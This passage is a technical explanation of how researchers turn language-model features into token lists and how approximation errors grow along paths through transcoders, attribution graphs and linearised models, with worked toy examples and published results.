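The direct path can become unreadable even in a shallow model. The case-study feature for the quotation mark `'` that opens a dictionary value, as in `{'name': '`, comes after the second MLP of GELU-2L. The researchers de-embedded its gradient at that MLP's input.

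On a single text, none of the top ten tokens made sense. They included `inex`, `έ` and `immer`, while the expected token, `'`, ranked 159th. The choice of text doesn't explain the strange tokens, because the list from the averaged gradient also had `corro`, `deton`, `έ` and `VERY` at the top, and `'` rose only to 87th.

The researchers expected the direct path to be harder to interpret here than in the first layer, because the second MLP might process more abstract information. They gave layer 48 of a gigantic transformer as an extreme example. They looked at the path anyway, since they couldn't rule out that it activated the feature. The list turned out to be unreadable even in the second layer of a two-layer model.

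They then checked some of the strange tokens with path patching, which changes what one component receives along one path and leaves everything else unchanged. They gave the second MLP the embedding of `corro` on the direct path, while every other component still processed `'`. The feature's activation rose by 0.108, so `corro` does contribute more than `'` on this path, as the list indicated.

The rise is small compared with the feature's activation of 4.535 on the short prompt `': '`. It is more interesting that the activation didn't fall, even though the patch removed the embedding of `'` from the direct path. The feature presumably detects the quotation mark from information the first layer added about it.

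The stepwise patching described earlier showed that the linear approximation made the list wrong for `VERY`. The list therefore mixes tokens that raise the feature slightly with tokens that only appear to, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

### What a random direction would give

Some token always comes first, so it helps to know what a list would look like if the feature had nothing to do with tokens. Suppose f is a random direction and the 48,262 embeddings are independent, equally long and spread evenly over all directions. The token scores then follow a normal distribution almost exactly. The expected maximum of N independent normal scores is approximately

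√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)) + 0.577 / √(2 ln N)

standard deviations above the mean, which for N = 48,262 is about 4.2. The standard deviation of a random cosine in d dimensions is 1/√d, so in the 512 dimensions of GELU-2L the best token would have a cosine of about 0.19 with f. Even the tenth-best token would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Ten tokens that stand well clear of the rest are therefore what one should expect from a meaningless direction.

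The same calculation gives a best cosine of about 0.15 for GPT-2 small and 0.07 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has more tokens but also many more dimensions. Zhang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.8, far above both.

Compared with the baseline, the expected token's rank looks like stronger evidence than the top ten tokens. Rank 159 is in the top 0.33% of the vocabulary, about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the direction were random, a token chosen in advance would rank that high only about once in 300 tries. So the direct path probably carries some information about `'`, but 158 other tokens score higher, and someone who didn't know what the feature does would not have picked it out.

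Real embeddings differ from this model, mostly in ways that make a random list look more meaningful or more extreme than we would expect from the calculation.

- *A shared mean.* The component that all the embeddings have in common leaves the ranking unchanged but shifts the cosines, so the figure of 0.19 applies only after subtracting the mean embedding.
- *Unequal lengths.* Suppose 1% of the embeddings are twice as long as the others. The best score for a random direction is then about 6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.2, and it nearly always belongs to one of the long embeddings.
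- *Dominant directions.* Zhang and colleagues note that the vectors in language models are not spread evenly but concentrate in certain directions. The effective number of dimensions is then smaller than 512, and high cosines occur more often by chance.
- *Similar tokens.* Variants such as `is` and `Is` tend to have similar embeddings, so a random direction that favours one will often favour the other. A few related tokens near the top can therefore be an accident.
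- *Rare tokens.* Training seldom updates the embedding of a token that hardly ever occurs, and the model loses little if a feature responds to it. The Greek letter `έ` is presumably such a token in GELU-2L, whose training text was web pages and Python code.

The later layers of Llama-3.1-8B provide a partial test of whether similar tokens are enough to make lists look coherent. If they were, Liu and Deng should have found coherent lists at all depths, but they didn't. A coherent list in an early layer is therefore unlikely to be an accident, at least by their criterion.

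A better baseline would use the model's own embedding matrix. One can de-embed a thousand random vectors with a single matrix product to see how high the best scores are and which tokens often score highly. One can also compare the rank of a particular token, such as `'`, for this feature with its ranks for many unrelated features. If the token is often in the top 200, its rank of 159 here is weak evidence of a specific link to the feature.

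### The paths through the first layer

The routes through the first layer explain more of the dictionary feature than the direct path does. The researchers pulled the feature vector back along each of these routes before de-embedding it.

| Path to the second MLP | Tokens at the top | Rank of the expected token |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, gradient from one text | `inex`, `έ`, `immer` | `'` is 159th |
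| Direct, average gradient | `corro`, `deton`, `έ`, `VERY` | `'` is 87th |
| First MLP | `=”`, `':'`, `="` | `'` is 102nd |
| Attention head 2 | `Î`, `)=\`, `))**(` | `:"` is 4th and `:'` is 5th |
| Attention head 2, then first MLP | `':` | `':` is 1st |

The path through the first MLP gives the most interesting list. Its top tokens all introduce a value, as in `"address"="123 Greenfield Lane"`, which is also the function of the quotation mark that activates the feature. Their meaning fits the feature better than that of the top tokens from the average gradient on the direct path, although `'` itself ranks slightly lower. The chance baseline also applies to this list, but chance is unlikely to explain several top tokens with the same function in code.

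The researchers also expressed the feature in terms of first-layer SAE features, using their decoder vectors in place of the token embeddings. The top first-layer feature fired on nearly the same texts as the dictionary feature, but often at very different strengths. The researchers had hoped that a handful of first-layer features would be enough, and were disappointed to find 512 with scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. However, if the scores of all 16,384 features were normally distributed, about 370 would be that far above the mean and about 750 would be that far away in either direction. A count of 512 is close to what unrelated features would produce, so it doesn't show that the dictionary feature depends on hundreds of others.

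Attention supplies the context. On a text that strongly activates the feature, the main contribution from first-layer attention came from head 2, which copied information from the `':` just before the quotation mark. This head's attention drops steeply as the two tokens get further apart. Two tokens closely related to `':` ranked fourth and fifth in its OV list, behind three odd tokens.

The researchers also put these odd tokens into prompts. When followed by a quotation mark, `Î` didn't activate the feature, while `))**(` activated it at 1.038, about a quarter of the activation with `':`. `Î` may have failed because of the gradient, or because head 2 doesn't attend to it.

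When the researchers also followed head 2's output through the first MLP, `':` moved to the top of the list, and `":` and `'):` were in the top ten. The word `perhaps` came fourth. This surprising result had some basis in the model's behavior, because `perhaps` activated the feature at 0.787 when placed in a prompt with a quotation mark.

The second layer's attention remains largely unexplored. Its contribution to the feature was negative, mostly because of a bias that is the same for every text. The lists for its heads were unreadable in a preliminary look.

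## How error accumulates along paths through several layers

Some token lists for GELU-2L became easier to read once the researchers followed tokens through the first layer, but each sublayer along the way added an approximation. A path through several layers needs many approximations, and whether its token scores are reliable depends on which ones it needs and whether their errors grow or cancel.

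### Five sources of error

| Source of error | Assumption | Direct path | Longer paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths left out | The missing paths contribute little | All other paths are missing | Fewer are missing as researchers add more |
| Normalisation constants | The divisor is the same for every token | At most once, at the feature's input | Once more for every sublayer |
| Fixed attention patterns | A head attends to the same positions whatever the tokens | Absent | At every head |
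| MLP linearisation | A gradient taken at one input holds for others | Absent | At every MLP, when using gradients |
| Transcoder reconstruction error | The transcoder's output equals the MLP's | Absent | At every MLP, when using transcoders |

The direct path avoids the last three errors but omits everything the other paths contribute. Adding longer paths recovers some of this but introduces new errors. In the GELU case studies, even the direct path starts from a linearised vector.

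Fixing attention patterns and normalisation constants causes no error when the aim is to divide a feature's activation on one text among paths. It does cause errors when researchers use the fixed values to predict the effect of a different token, and a token list implies predictions of this kind. Missing paths and reconstruction error affect both uses.

### Counting the paths

In GELU-2L, a token's embedding can skip the first attention sublayer or pass through one of its eight heads, which gives nine options. It can then skip the first MLP or pass through it, and it has nine options again at the second attention sublayer. Ignoring the positions that the heads copy from, this makes 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 paths to the input of the second MLP, including the direct path.

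Of the other 161 paths, 17 pass through one sublayer, 80 through two and 64 through three. Exactly half of the 162 paths include the first MLP. If one also counts source positions, there are 7,362 paths at the tenth position of a text.

For a model with H heads per layer, the number of paths to the MLP in layer l, again ignoring source positions, is

(H + 1)^(l+1) × 2^l.

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, which gives about 2.7 trillion paths to the MLP in layer 8. The count doesn't show how much each path contributes, and the direct path can matter far more than its share of the total.

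The count also depends on the MLPs being linear. An attention head with fixed attention weights processes each part of its input separately, because its OV circuit is a matrix, but an MLP doesn't. The toy MLP from before has the feature score ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1). If token A supplies (2, 0) and a head adds (−2, 3), the MLP receives (0, 3) and the feature's score is 3.5. If the MLP received the two parts separately, the scores would be 2 and 4, which add up to 6.

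So the 3.5 cannot be divided uniquely between the token and the head. Linearising the MLP at (0, 3), where its gradient is (0, 1.5), assigns 0 to the token, 4.5 to the head and −1 to a constant, but a gradient from another input would divide the score differently. Without linearisation, the first MLP's output cannot be split, so the 162 paths reduce to 90 separate terms, made up of the 81 paths that avoid the MLP and nine ways for its output to reach the next MLP.

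### How errors combine

Suppose a path has n steps, and the estimate for step k is off by a relative error ε_k. The contribution along the path is a product, so the estimate is the true contribution multiplied by

(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) … (1 + ε_n).

If every step is 10% too high, the estimate after four steps is 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times the true value. If the errors are instead independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10%, they partly cancel. The total relative error is then approximately the sum of the per-step errors ε_k. Their variances add, so the total error after n steps has a standard deviation of about √n × 10%.

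| Steps | All errors +10% | All errors −10% | Independent errors of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10% | −10% | 10% |
| 4 | +46% | −34% | 20% |
| 12 | +214% | −72% | about 35% |

The aligned columns show too much error if some steps overestimate and others underestimate. The last column shows too little if the steps share a cause of error. For example, the sparsity penalty in a transcoder's training favors small activations in every layer, which could make the estimates too low at many steps in a row. Paths can also share errors. In GELU-2L, 81 paths use the same gradient of the first MLP, so summing them doesn't average out a mistake in that gradient.

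Both assumptions fail when contributions cancel. Suppose a step combines contributions of 5 and −4, each with an independent error of 10%. The total is 1, but its error is about √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64, or 64%. A threshold can cause an even larger error, because if a transcoder feature wrongly appears inactive, the estimate omits everything that passes through it.

Scaling every token's score by the same factor doesn't change the order of a token list, so even an error of 214% could leave the ranking intact, though it would affect comparisons with other paths and sums of their lists. An error in the direction of the pulled-back vector does reorder the tokens. If each step turns the vector in an unrelated direction, its final cosine with the true vector is roughly the product of the cosines for each step. A cosine of 0.95 per step then leaves 0.81 after four steps and 0.54 after twelve.

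### Carrying a feature backwards

For transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues give a rule for each kind of step. They start from the encoder vector f' of the feature they want to explain. Suppose an earlier component with input x contributes a' to that feature. The aim is to find a new vector f that gives the same contribution at the component's input:

f · x = a'.

If the component is a transcoder feature, the new vector is

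f = (f' · f_dec) f_enc.

If the component is an attention head, and the path comes from position i to position j, they pull f' back through the OV circuit as before and multiply it by the fixed attention weight:

f = a_ij W_OV^T f'.

At each LayerNorm, they also apply the rescaling constant mentioned earlier. (Their appendix gives it as the stream's length before normalisation divided by its length after, but a frozen LayerNorm requires the reverse.)

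The procedure then repeats with f in place of f'. At any point, the dot product of the current vector with the token embedding gives the token's contribution along that path. A complete path therefore ends in a de-embedding, but the researchers use only the score for the token actually present. They note that the whole method is equivalent to multiplying inputs by gradients, a standard way of attributing a network's output.

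One of the transcoder features that replaced the toy MLP has encoder vector (−1, 1) and bias −1. Suppose that f' · f_dec = 1 and that the current position holds token C. The head that swaps coordinates puts 40% of its attention on an earlier A and the rest on a start marker that contributes nothing. Ignoring normalisation, the head adds 0.4 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.8), so the stream is (0, 3.8) and the feature's activation is 3.8 − 1 = 2.8.

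| Source | Vector pulled back | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Token C, through the transcoder feature | (−1, 1) | 3 |
| Earlier token A, through the head and the transcoder feature | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.8 |
| Bias of the transcoder feature | none | −1 |
| Total | | 2.8 |

Now replace the earlier A with another C. The vector (0.4, −0.4) predicts a contribution of −1.2, which would lower the activation to 0.8. But if the head gives the new C 90% of its attention, the contribution is −2.7, the sum is negative, and the ReLU sets the activation to zero. The vector, which was exact for the original text, gives the wrong prediction here because the replacement changed both the attention and the set of active features.

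### When the contributions add up

In the example, the contributions add up to the transcoder feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues state the conditions for this in general: the transcoders must have zero error, and the graph must include every path and every bias. The total is wrong if any of these conditions fails:

- If a transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, the parts that the researchers trace don't add up to the stream the model really has. The total is off by the dot product of f with the difference.
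- If a path is missing, so is its term. Without the path through the head, the example would give 2 instead of 2.8.
- The pulled-back vector doesn't include the feature's bias. Without the bias, the total in the example would be 3.8.

There are far too many paths to trace them all, so the researchers' algorithm extends all current paths by one step, keeps only the N with the highest contributions, and repeats. Because it ranks contributions by signed value, it tends to discard negative ones, and the rest can add up to more than the true total. The researchers suggest adding error nodes to the graph to account for transcoder error and missing paths.

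Contributions that add up at one step shouldn't be added across steps. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced transcoder features in image models. They started with one unit of credit at the output, and each node passed its credit back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. They note that summing over the whole graph counts the same credit again at every depth, so the total can exceed one.

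### Error nodes and what they measure

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made error nodes central to their method, which they applied to an 18-layer model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each text, they built a local replacement model in which transcoders replace the MLPs, and the attention patterns and normalisation divisors stay fixed at their values on that text. They then added error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction, so that every activation and output matches the original model exactly.

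The corrections are specific to the text, so the match holds only for that text, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also explains. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active features, outputs and errors. Error nodes contribute to later nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there.

Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with influential nodes counting more. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the tokens. Replacement is stricter because a path has to avoid error nodes at every step. If 10% of every node's input came from error nodes, completeness would be 0.90, but replacement would be 0.9⁴ = 0.66 for paths of four steps and 0.28 for paths of twelve.

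Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with 10 million features each. A per-layer transcoder, the ordinary kind, reproduces one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The table shows the transcoders' scores on one example prompt and their average path lengths on another. The last column is completeness raised to the power of the path length, which is what the replacement score would be if errors entered equally at every step.

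| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length | Completeness to that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.40 |

The close match may be partly luck, since it combines two prompts. But it suggests that per-layer transcoders do so much worse on replacement because their paths have more steps, even though they lose barely more at each one.

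Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging steps. On a prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to follow and has fewer places for errors to enter. However, Ameisen and colleagues warn that its causal structure differs from the model's. In the same example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but this did not appear in the cross-layer graph. If the model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful even though it shows less error.

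A later library for training cross-layer transcoders, *CLT-Forge* (2026), reports higher scores, with a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Error nodes therefore supply only about 5% of the inputs, even though the transcoders explain just 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

Part of the reason may be how the scores treat signs. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each contribution, or set negative ones to zero, before computing shares. Suppose two features contribute 5 and −4 to a node, and an error node contributes 1. The error is half of the total of 2, but with absolute values its share is only 10%. The scores therefore don't measure how accurate a contribution is. They also depend on what counts as explained. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the website Neuronpedia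 counts only the features that someone has grouped, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for a full graph.

### Leaving out nodes to make a graph readable

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph to make it readable. Pruning removes paths, which adds to the error. On one prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness (the weighted share of inputs that the graph explains) fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55, their default setting, and to 0.58 with 27.

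Other studies make similar cuts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces only the 7,500 most influential features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95%. These thresholds limit what pruning removes but not reconstruction error.

Error nodes can also be concentrated on the tokens that matter most to an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the text. The input was unlike the transcoder's training text, and the same can be true of rare tokens in de-embedding lists.

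The scores also leave out errors from fixed attention. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attends to that word only because "Aunt" is repeated. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list the same limitation for *circuit-tracer*, their open-source version of the method for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The contributions it computes are exact once the attention patterns and divisors are frozen, but a graph dominated by error nodes may miss important mechanisms.

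### Error after a change to the model

The error terms make the local replacement model match the original model on the text it was built for, so accumulated error appears only when something in the model is changed. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew substantially from layer to layer.

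The direction of the effects became less accurate gradually, but their size could be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors cause the errors in size. When a change makes the residual-stream vector longer, the original model divides by a larger number, while the replacement model still divides by the old one, so the change grows.

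The graph estimated relative importance more accurately. Its influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured by removing one feature and observing the change in another. This is encouraging for methods that need only an order, such as token lists. But the test removed features that were active in the text, and their effects are easier to predict than those of tokens that aren't there.

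The same group also ran the replacement model without error corrections, so that every layer received the errors of earlier ones. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest cases. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7%. If these figures refer to squared length, as the training objective suggests, the error vectors are about 34% and 47% of the length used for normalisation. The 10% per step in the calculation above would then be optimistic, although a particular feature may be insensitive to most of the error.

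### Exact linear maps for one text

It is possible to avoid reconstruction error altogether. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, turns the whole model into a linear map for one text. The method needs no transcoder and leaves out no paths. It writes each nonlinear operation as A(x) · x, freezes A(x) at its value on the text, and takes the gradient of what remains. The output is then

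y = Σ_i J_i x_i,

with one matrix J_i for each token embedding x_i.

The frozen parts are the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the gates inside the MLPs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes nonlinearities in a similar way to make a Gemma model with per-layer transcoders linear around one prompt, but its transcoders only approximate the MLPs, while Golden's map uses the MLPs themselves. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, Golden's map reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. An alternative version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* gives an error of about 10⁻⁶, probably because of less precise arithmetic, but both errors are negligible.

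Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input doesn't reproduce the output. For example, the Swish activation function multiplies its input x by a gate, sigmoid(x), so its value at x = 1 is 0.73. Freezing the gate at 0.73 gives the line 0.73x, which matches Swish exactly at x = 1. The gradient there is 0.93 because it also includes the change in the gate, so multiplying it by the input gives 0.93 instead of 0.73.

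The frozen line reproduces the original text exactly, but away from that point it can predict a change less accurately than the tangent, which uses the gradient and a constant. At x = 2, the true value is 1.76, the frozen line predicts 1.46, and the tangent predicts 1.66.

Golden stresses that the map holds only at the input where it was computed and would be extremely different a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models because they receive only the embeddings of real tokens. It still seriously limits de-embedding, because swapping a token is a large step. One can pull a feature back through J_i and take the dot product of the resulting vector with each of the 50,000 embeddings, but only the score of the token already at that position is part of an exact sum.

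Golden did something similar for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", matching rows of the matrices to token embeddings by cosine similarity. The matches included "bridge", "Marin" and "is" from the prompt. This shows which tokens the map connects to the output, but it doesn't test what effect other tokens would have. The method also requires layers without biases, as in many recent models but not GPT-2.

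An exact total also doesn't guarantee that the division among tokens is right. Suppose a gate multiplies two inputs, 2 from one token and 3 from another, to give 6. Freezing the first input gives a linear map that multiplies the second input by 2, which credits all 6 to the second token. If the second input is frozen instead, the first token gets all the credit. Both maps reproduce the output exactly, so choosing between them requires a reason to hold one input fixed, or an experiment that changes one token and leaves the other alone.

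## Token scores that include the early layers' computation

Several methods score every vocabulary token and include some of the computation between the embedding and the feature. Some carry the feature back towards the first layer, where token lists work best, and others carry each token forward to the feature. A raw token list also covers the whole vocabulary but leaves out everything the model does after the embedding, while an exact map for one text covers only the tokens in that text.

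### Composing a feature from first-layer features

Later features often build on things that first-layer transcoder features already detect, such as surnames. Let f be the encoder vector of the later feature, and let first-layer feature i have encoder vector g_i, decoder vector d_i and bias b_i. The strength of the connection between them is the fixed dot product from earlier,

c_i = d_i · f,

or, if an attention head h carries the information from an earlier position,

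c_i = d_i · (W_OV^h)^T f.

A researcher can find the first-layer features with the largest c_i and de-embed each one as W_E^T g_i. This gives several token lists, each with a connection strength, instead of a single list.

To get a single score per token, one can add up the connections, each multiplied by how strongly the token activates the first-layer feature:

S(t) = Σ_i c_i ReLU(g_i · e_t + b_i).

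The toy transcoder from earlier has one feature with encoder vector (1, 0.5) and no bias, and another with encoder vector (−1, 1) and bias −1. Suppose their decoder vectors are (−0.5, 0) and (1, 0), and the later feature is f = (1, 0.5). The connections are then −0.5 and 1.

| Token | Token score | Activation of (1, 0.5) | Activation of (−1, 1) | Added by the first MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
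| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |

A ranks first in the raw list, but C activates the feature most once the first MLP has run. Someone who looked up only the strongest connection would also find C, which ranks first in the list for (−1, 1).

Multiplying the weights together without the formula's ReLU would give A a contribution of −3 instead of −1, because (−1, 1) has a token score of −2 for A and would count as negative even though it is inactive.

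This score omits the first attention sublayer's contribution to the first MLP's input, along with every sublayer between the first MLP and the feature except a chosen head. The transcoder's reconstruction error also affects the score.

### Two-digit years in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to study how GPT-2 small continues a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". The model tends to predict a number greater than 37, and earlier research had found that the layer-10 MLP is important for this. When they traced one prompt through their transcoders, the most important paths ran from first-layer features through head 1 of layer 9 to features in the layer-10 transcoder.

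They then generated all 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit year, and selected the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. On these prompts, the first-layer features that contributed most through head 1 had two-digit numbers at the top of their token lists. Two-digit numbers also appeared in the lists of the first-layer features whose connections were strongest based on the weights alone.

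The researchers selected features that vary with the year, so their response to years on the prompts is unsurprising. The result from the weights is better evidence, because the selection did not require the connections to lead back to two-digit tokens. Only 100 of about 50,000 vocabulary entries are two-digit numbers, so a random list of ten tokens would include one about 2% of the time.

For the three features with the most variable activations, Dunefsky and colleagues also plotted a "de-embedding score" for every two-digit year. For each feature, the scores were highest for years where the feature promotes later years and suppresses earlier ones. This suggests a simple mechanism in which each feature fires on a certain range of years and raises the logits of the years that follow.

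The paper's main text describes these scores as an input-invariant measure of how much a year makes the feature fire, but it doesn't give a separate formula for them. The usual formula, W_E^T f, would measure the effect of having the year at the feature's own position. In these prompts that position holds `17`, and the year reaches it through head 1. A score that measures the year's effect through head 1 would therefore fit the task better, but the main text doesn't make clear whether these scores do that.

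The plots compare the scores with what each feature promotes. A more direct check would compare each year's score with the feature's activation on the prompt containing that year. The same 100 prompts would be enough.

The researchers also tested how many of these features the model needs by setting all but the top k to zero. With fewer than 24, transcoder features did better than the same number of MLP neurons, and a few features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. Its effect on the logits was nearly the same for every year, so it promoted wrong answers along with right ones.

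### Passing every token through the first MLP

One can get a similar score without a transcoder by running the first MLP on every token. The result is an effective embedding,

ê_t = e_t + MLP0(LN(e_t)),

and f · ê_t replaces the raw token score. To isolate what the first MLP adds, one can drop e_t and keep only the second term. For a later attention head, the score is ((W_OV)^T f) · ê_t.

In the toy example, the effective embeddings are (1, 0) for A, (0.25, 1) for B and (1.25, 3) for C. Their dot products with f are 1, 0.75 and 2.75, which match the totals in the table because the toy transcoder has no error. In a real model, the two methods differ by the transcoder's reconstruction error, and the effective embedding is more accurate. However, it doesn't provide the breakdown into first-layer features that would explain why C scores highest.

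The calculation handles the MLP's nonlinearity and its LayerNorm exactly for each token, so it avoids the gradient that made some of the GELU lists unreliable. For the dictionary feature in GELU-2L, it would remove one of the two gradients on the path through the first MLP. The second MLP would still need a gradient because the feature comes after it.

The weak point of these scores is how they handle attention. In GPT-2, the first MLP reads the stream after the first attention sublayer, so the scores depend on what we assume that sublayer contributes. The formula above assumes it contributes nothing. We could instead assume that every head attends only to the token itself, which adds Σ_h W_OV^h LN(e_t) and a bias to the MLP's input. Neither assumption is quite accurate when the model processes a text. The Pythia models don't require this choice, because their first MLP reads the token embedding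 directly.

### Running the model on a single token

If one layer of computation improves the scores, it is natural to include every layer up to the feature. The simplest way is to run the model on a start marker followed by token t, then read the feature at its own layer:

s_t = f · x_l([start, t]).

This score is exact and includes every path through every sublayer, with the correct normalisation and attention. For GPT-2, computing the scores for all features in all layers takes about 50,000 runs on two-token texts. The context is always empty.

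Dooms and Wilhelm did this for a public set of GPT-2 small SAEs. In layer 8, the ninth of twelve, 76% of the features responded to at least one lone token. When Dooms and Wilhelm used lone tokens to predict which inputs activate a feature, 39% of those features matched the top lone token and 66% matched at least one, or about 30% and 50% of all layer-8 features. So even at this layer, a list of single tokens is a useful guide to perhaps half the features, provided that the token scores include the early layers' computation.

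Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation concerns the SAEs more than the model. In ordinary text, some short sequences of tokens are millions of times more common than others. An SAE can reduce its training error a lot by learning to reconstruct the vectors for the most common ones. Its error on lone tokens was lower for more common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. A clear token list may therefore reflect the statistics of the training text rather than anything important in the model's computation.

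The same model can also seem more or less token-based depending on how many features the SAE has. In larger SAEs, fewer lone tokens strongly activate each feature, because there are enough features for individual tokens to have their own.

To separate token information from the rest, they trained *tokenized* SAEs, which add a learned vector u_t for the current token to the reconstruction:

x̂ = Σ_i z_i f_dec,i + b + u_t.

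Each u_t starts as the residual-stream vector from the lone-token run. The remaining features no longer have to reconstruct the token, and fewer than 5% of them responded to any lone token. At equal reconstruction quality, these SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features than ordinary SAEs in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They also did better in every layer from 5 to 11, with no visible decline in deeper layers.

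The table gives results for Pythia-1.4B, measured as the increase in the model's loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the residual stream.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Tokenized SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The token vector still helps in layer 20, though proportionally less than in layer 12. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the exact figures may change with more training.

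Lone-token runs miss everything that depends on context, including the 24% of layer-8 features that no lone token activates. Some of those features may respond to short phrases, but a minority of layer-8 features stayed inactive on all of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found that these inactive features had more interesting meanings than the rest.

An empty context can also distort the scores it does produce. With only a start marker before the token, each head splits its attention between the marker and the token itself, so what a head copies from the token's own position may count for more than it would in a long text. A word ending such as `kowski` is also an unusual input without the start of a name before it.

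### Using weights to propose tokens and runs to check them

WeightLens, the method in *Circuit Insights*, combines first-layer token lists, connections between features and lone-token runs. It works through the transcoders from the first layer to the last. For each feature it

- de-embeds the encoder vector and keeps tokens whose scores are far above the mean, by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B;
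- finds features in earlier layers with connections at least 3 standard deviations out, and adds the tokens that describe them;
- runs the model on these candidates and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

The last step, checking the candidates against the model, is needed because many of them are probably noise. If a feature were a random direction and its scores followed a normal distribution, about 1.6 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would still pass the threshold of 4. Among the roughly 16,000 features in one Gemma transcoder, about 22 would pass the threshold of 3 by chance, and a feature in layer 20 can connect to features in twenty earlier layers.

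WeightLens checks a token by running the model on it without context. Running the model on every token this way would therefore find all the tokens that WeightLens validates, and others that its thresholds exclude. WeightLens takes less computation, and the connections also suggest how a token activates the feature.

The share of features with validated tokens depends strongly on depth, which the overall figures given earlier don't show. In Gemma and Llama, the share was high in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers, and partly recovered towards the end. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was the hardest to interpret. Most of its features responded to very specific patterns in context, even though only about six were active at a time. Some features in later layers connected a token to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

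GPT-2 showed no such drop in the middle layers. *Circuit Insights* suggests that rotary position encoding may explain the difference, since it adds nonlinearity in Gemma and Llama and GPT-2 doesn't use it. This is hard to confirm from three models that also differ in size, training data and transcoders.

The validated descriptions were generally clearer than those a language model wrote after reading a feature's most activating texts. New texts based on the validated descriptions also activated the feature more reliably. But these descriptions scored lower on purity, meaning that the features also fired on inputs the descriptions didn't cover. This is to be expected, because the method finds tokens sufficient to activate a feature but not everything else that activates it.

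Results from a companion method, CircuitLens, also suggest that single lists fail in the middle layers because features there can be activated through several different routes. CircuitLens groups the texts that activate a feature by which heads and earlier features contributed. It found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

### Following a token swap through every layer

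Runs on a single token include every layer but no context. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) adds context by taking gradients on ordinary text. It has one version for the tokens a feature promotes and another, discussed here, for the tokens that activate it.

A sublayer adds its output to the stream, so a small change δ in its input becomes (I + J)δ in the stream after it, where J is the matrix of the sublayer's derivatives. Carrying the feature back through n sublayers gives the vector

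v^T = f^T (I + J_n) … (I + J_2)(I + J_1).

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2^n terms, one for each choice of which sublayers to pass through. The term that skips them all is f itself, so raw de-embedding is the special case in which every J is zero. A single backward pass computes the whole product without listing the terms.

The score of token t measures how well replacing the current token x with t matches the direction v:

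s_t = v · (e_t − e_x) / ‖e_t − e_x‖.

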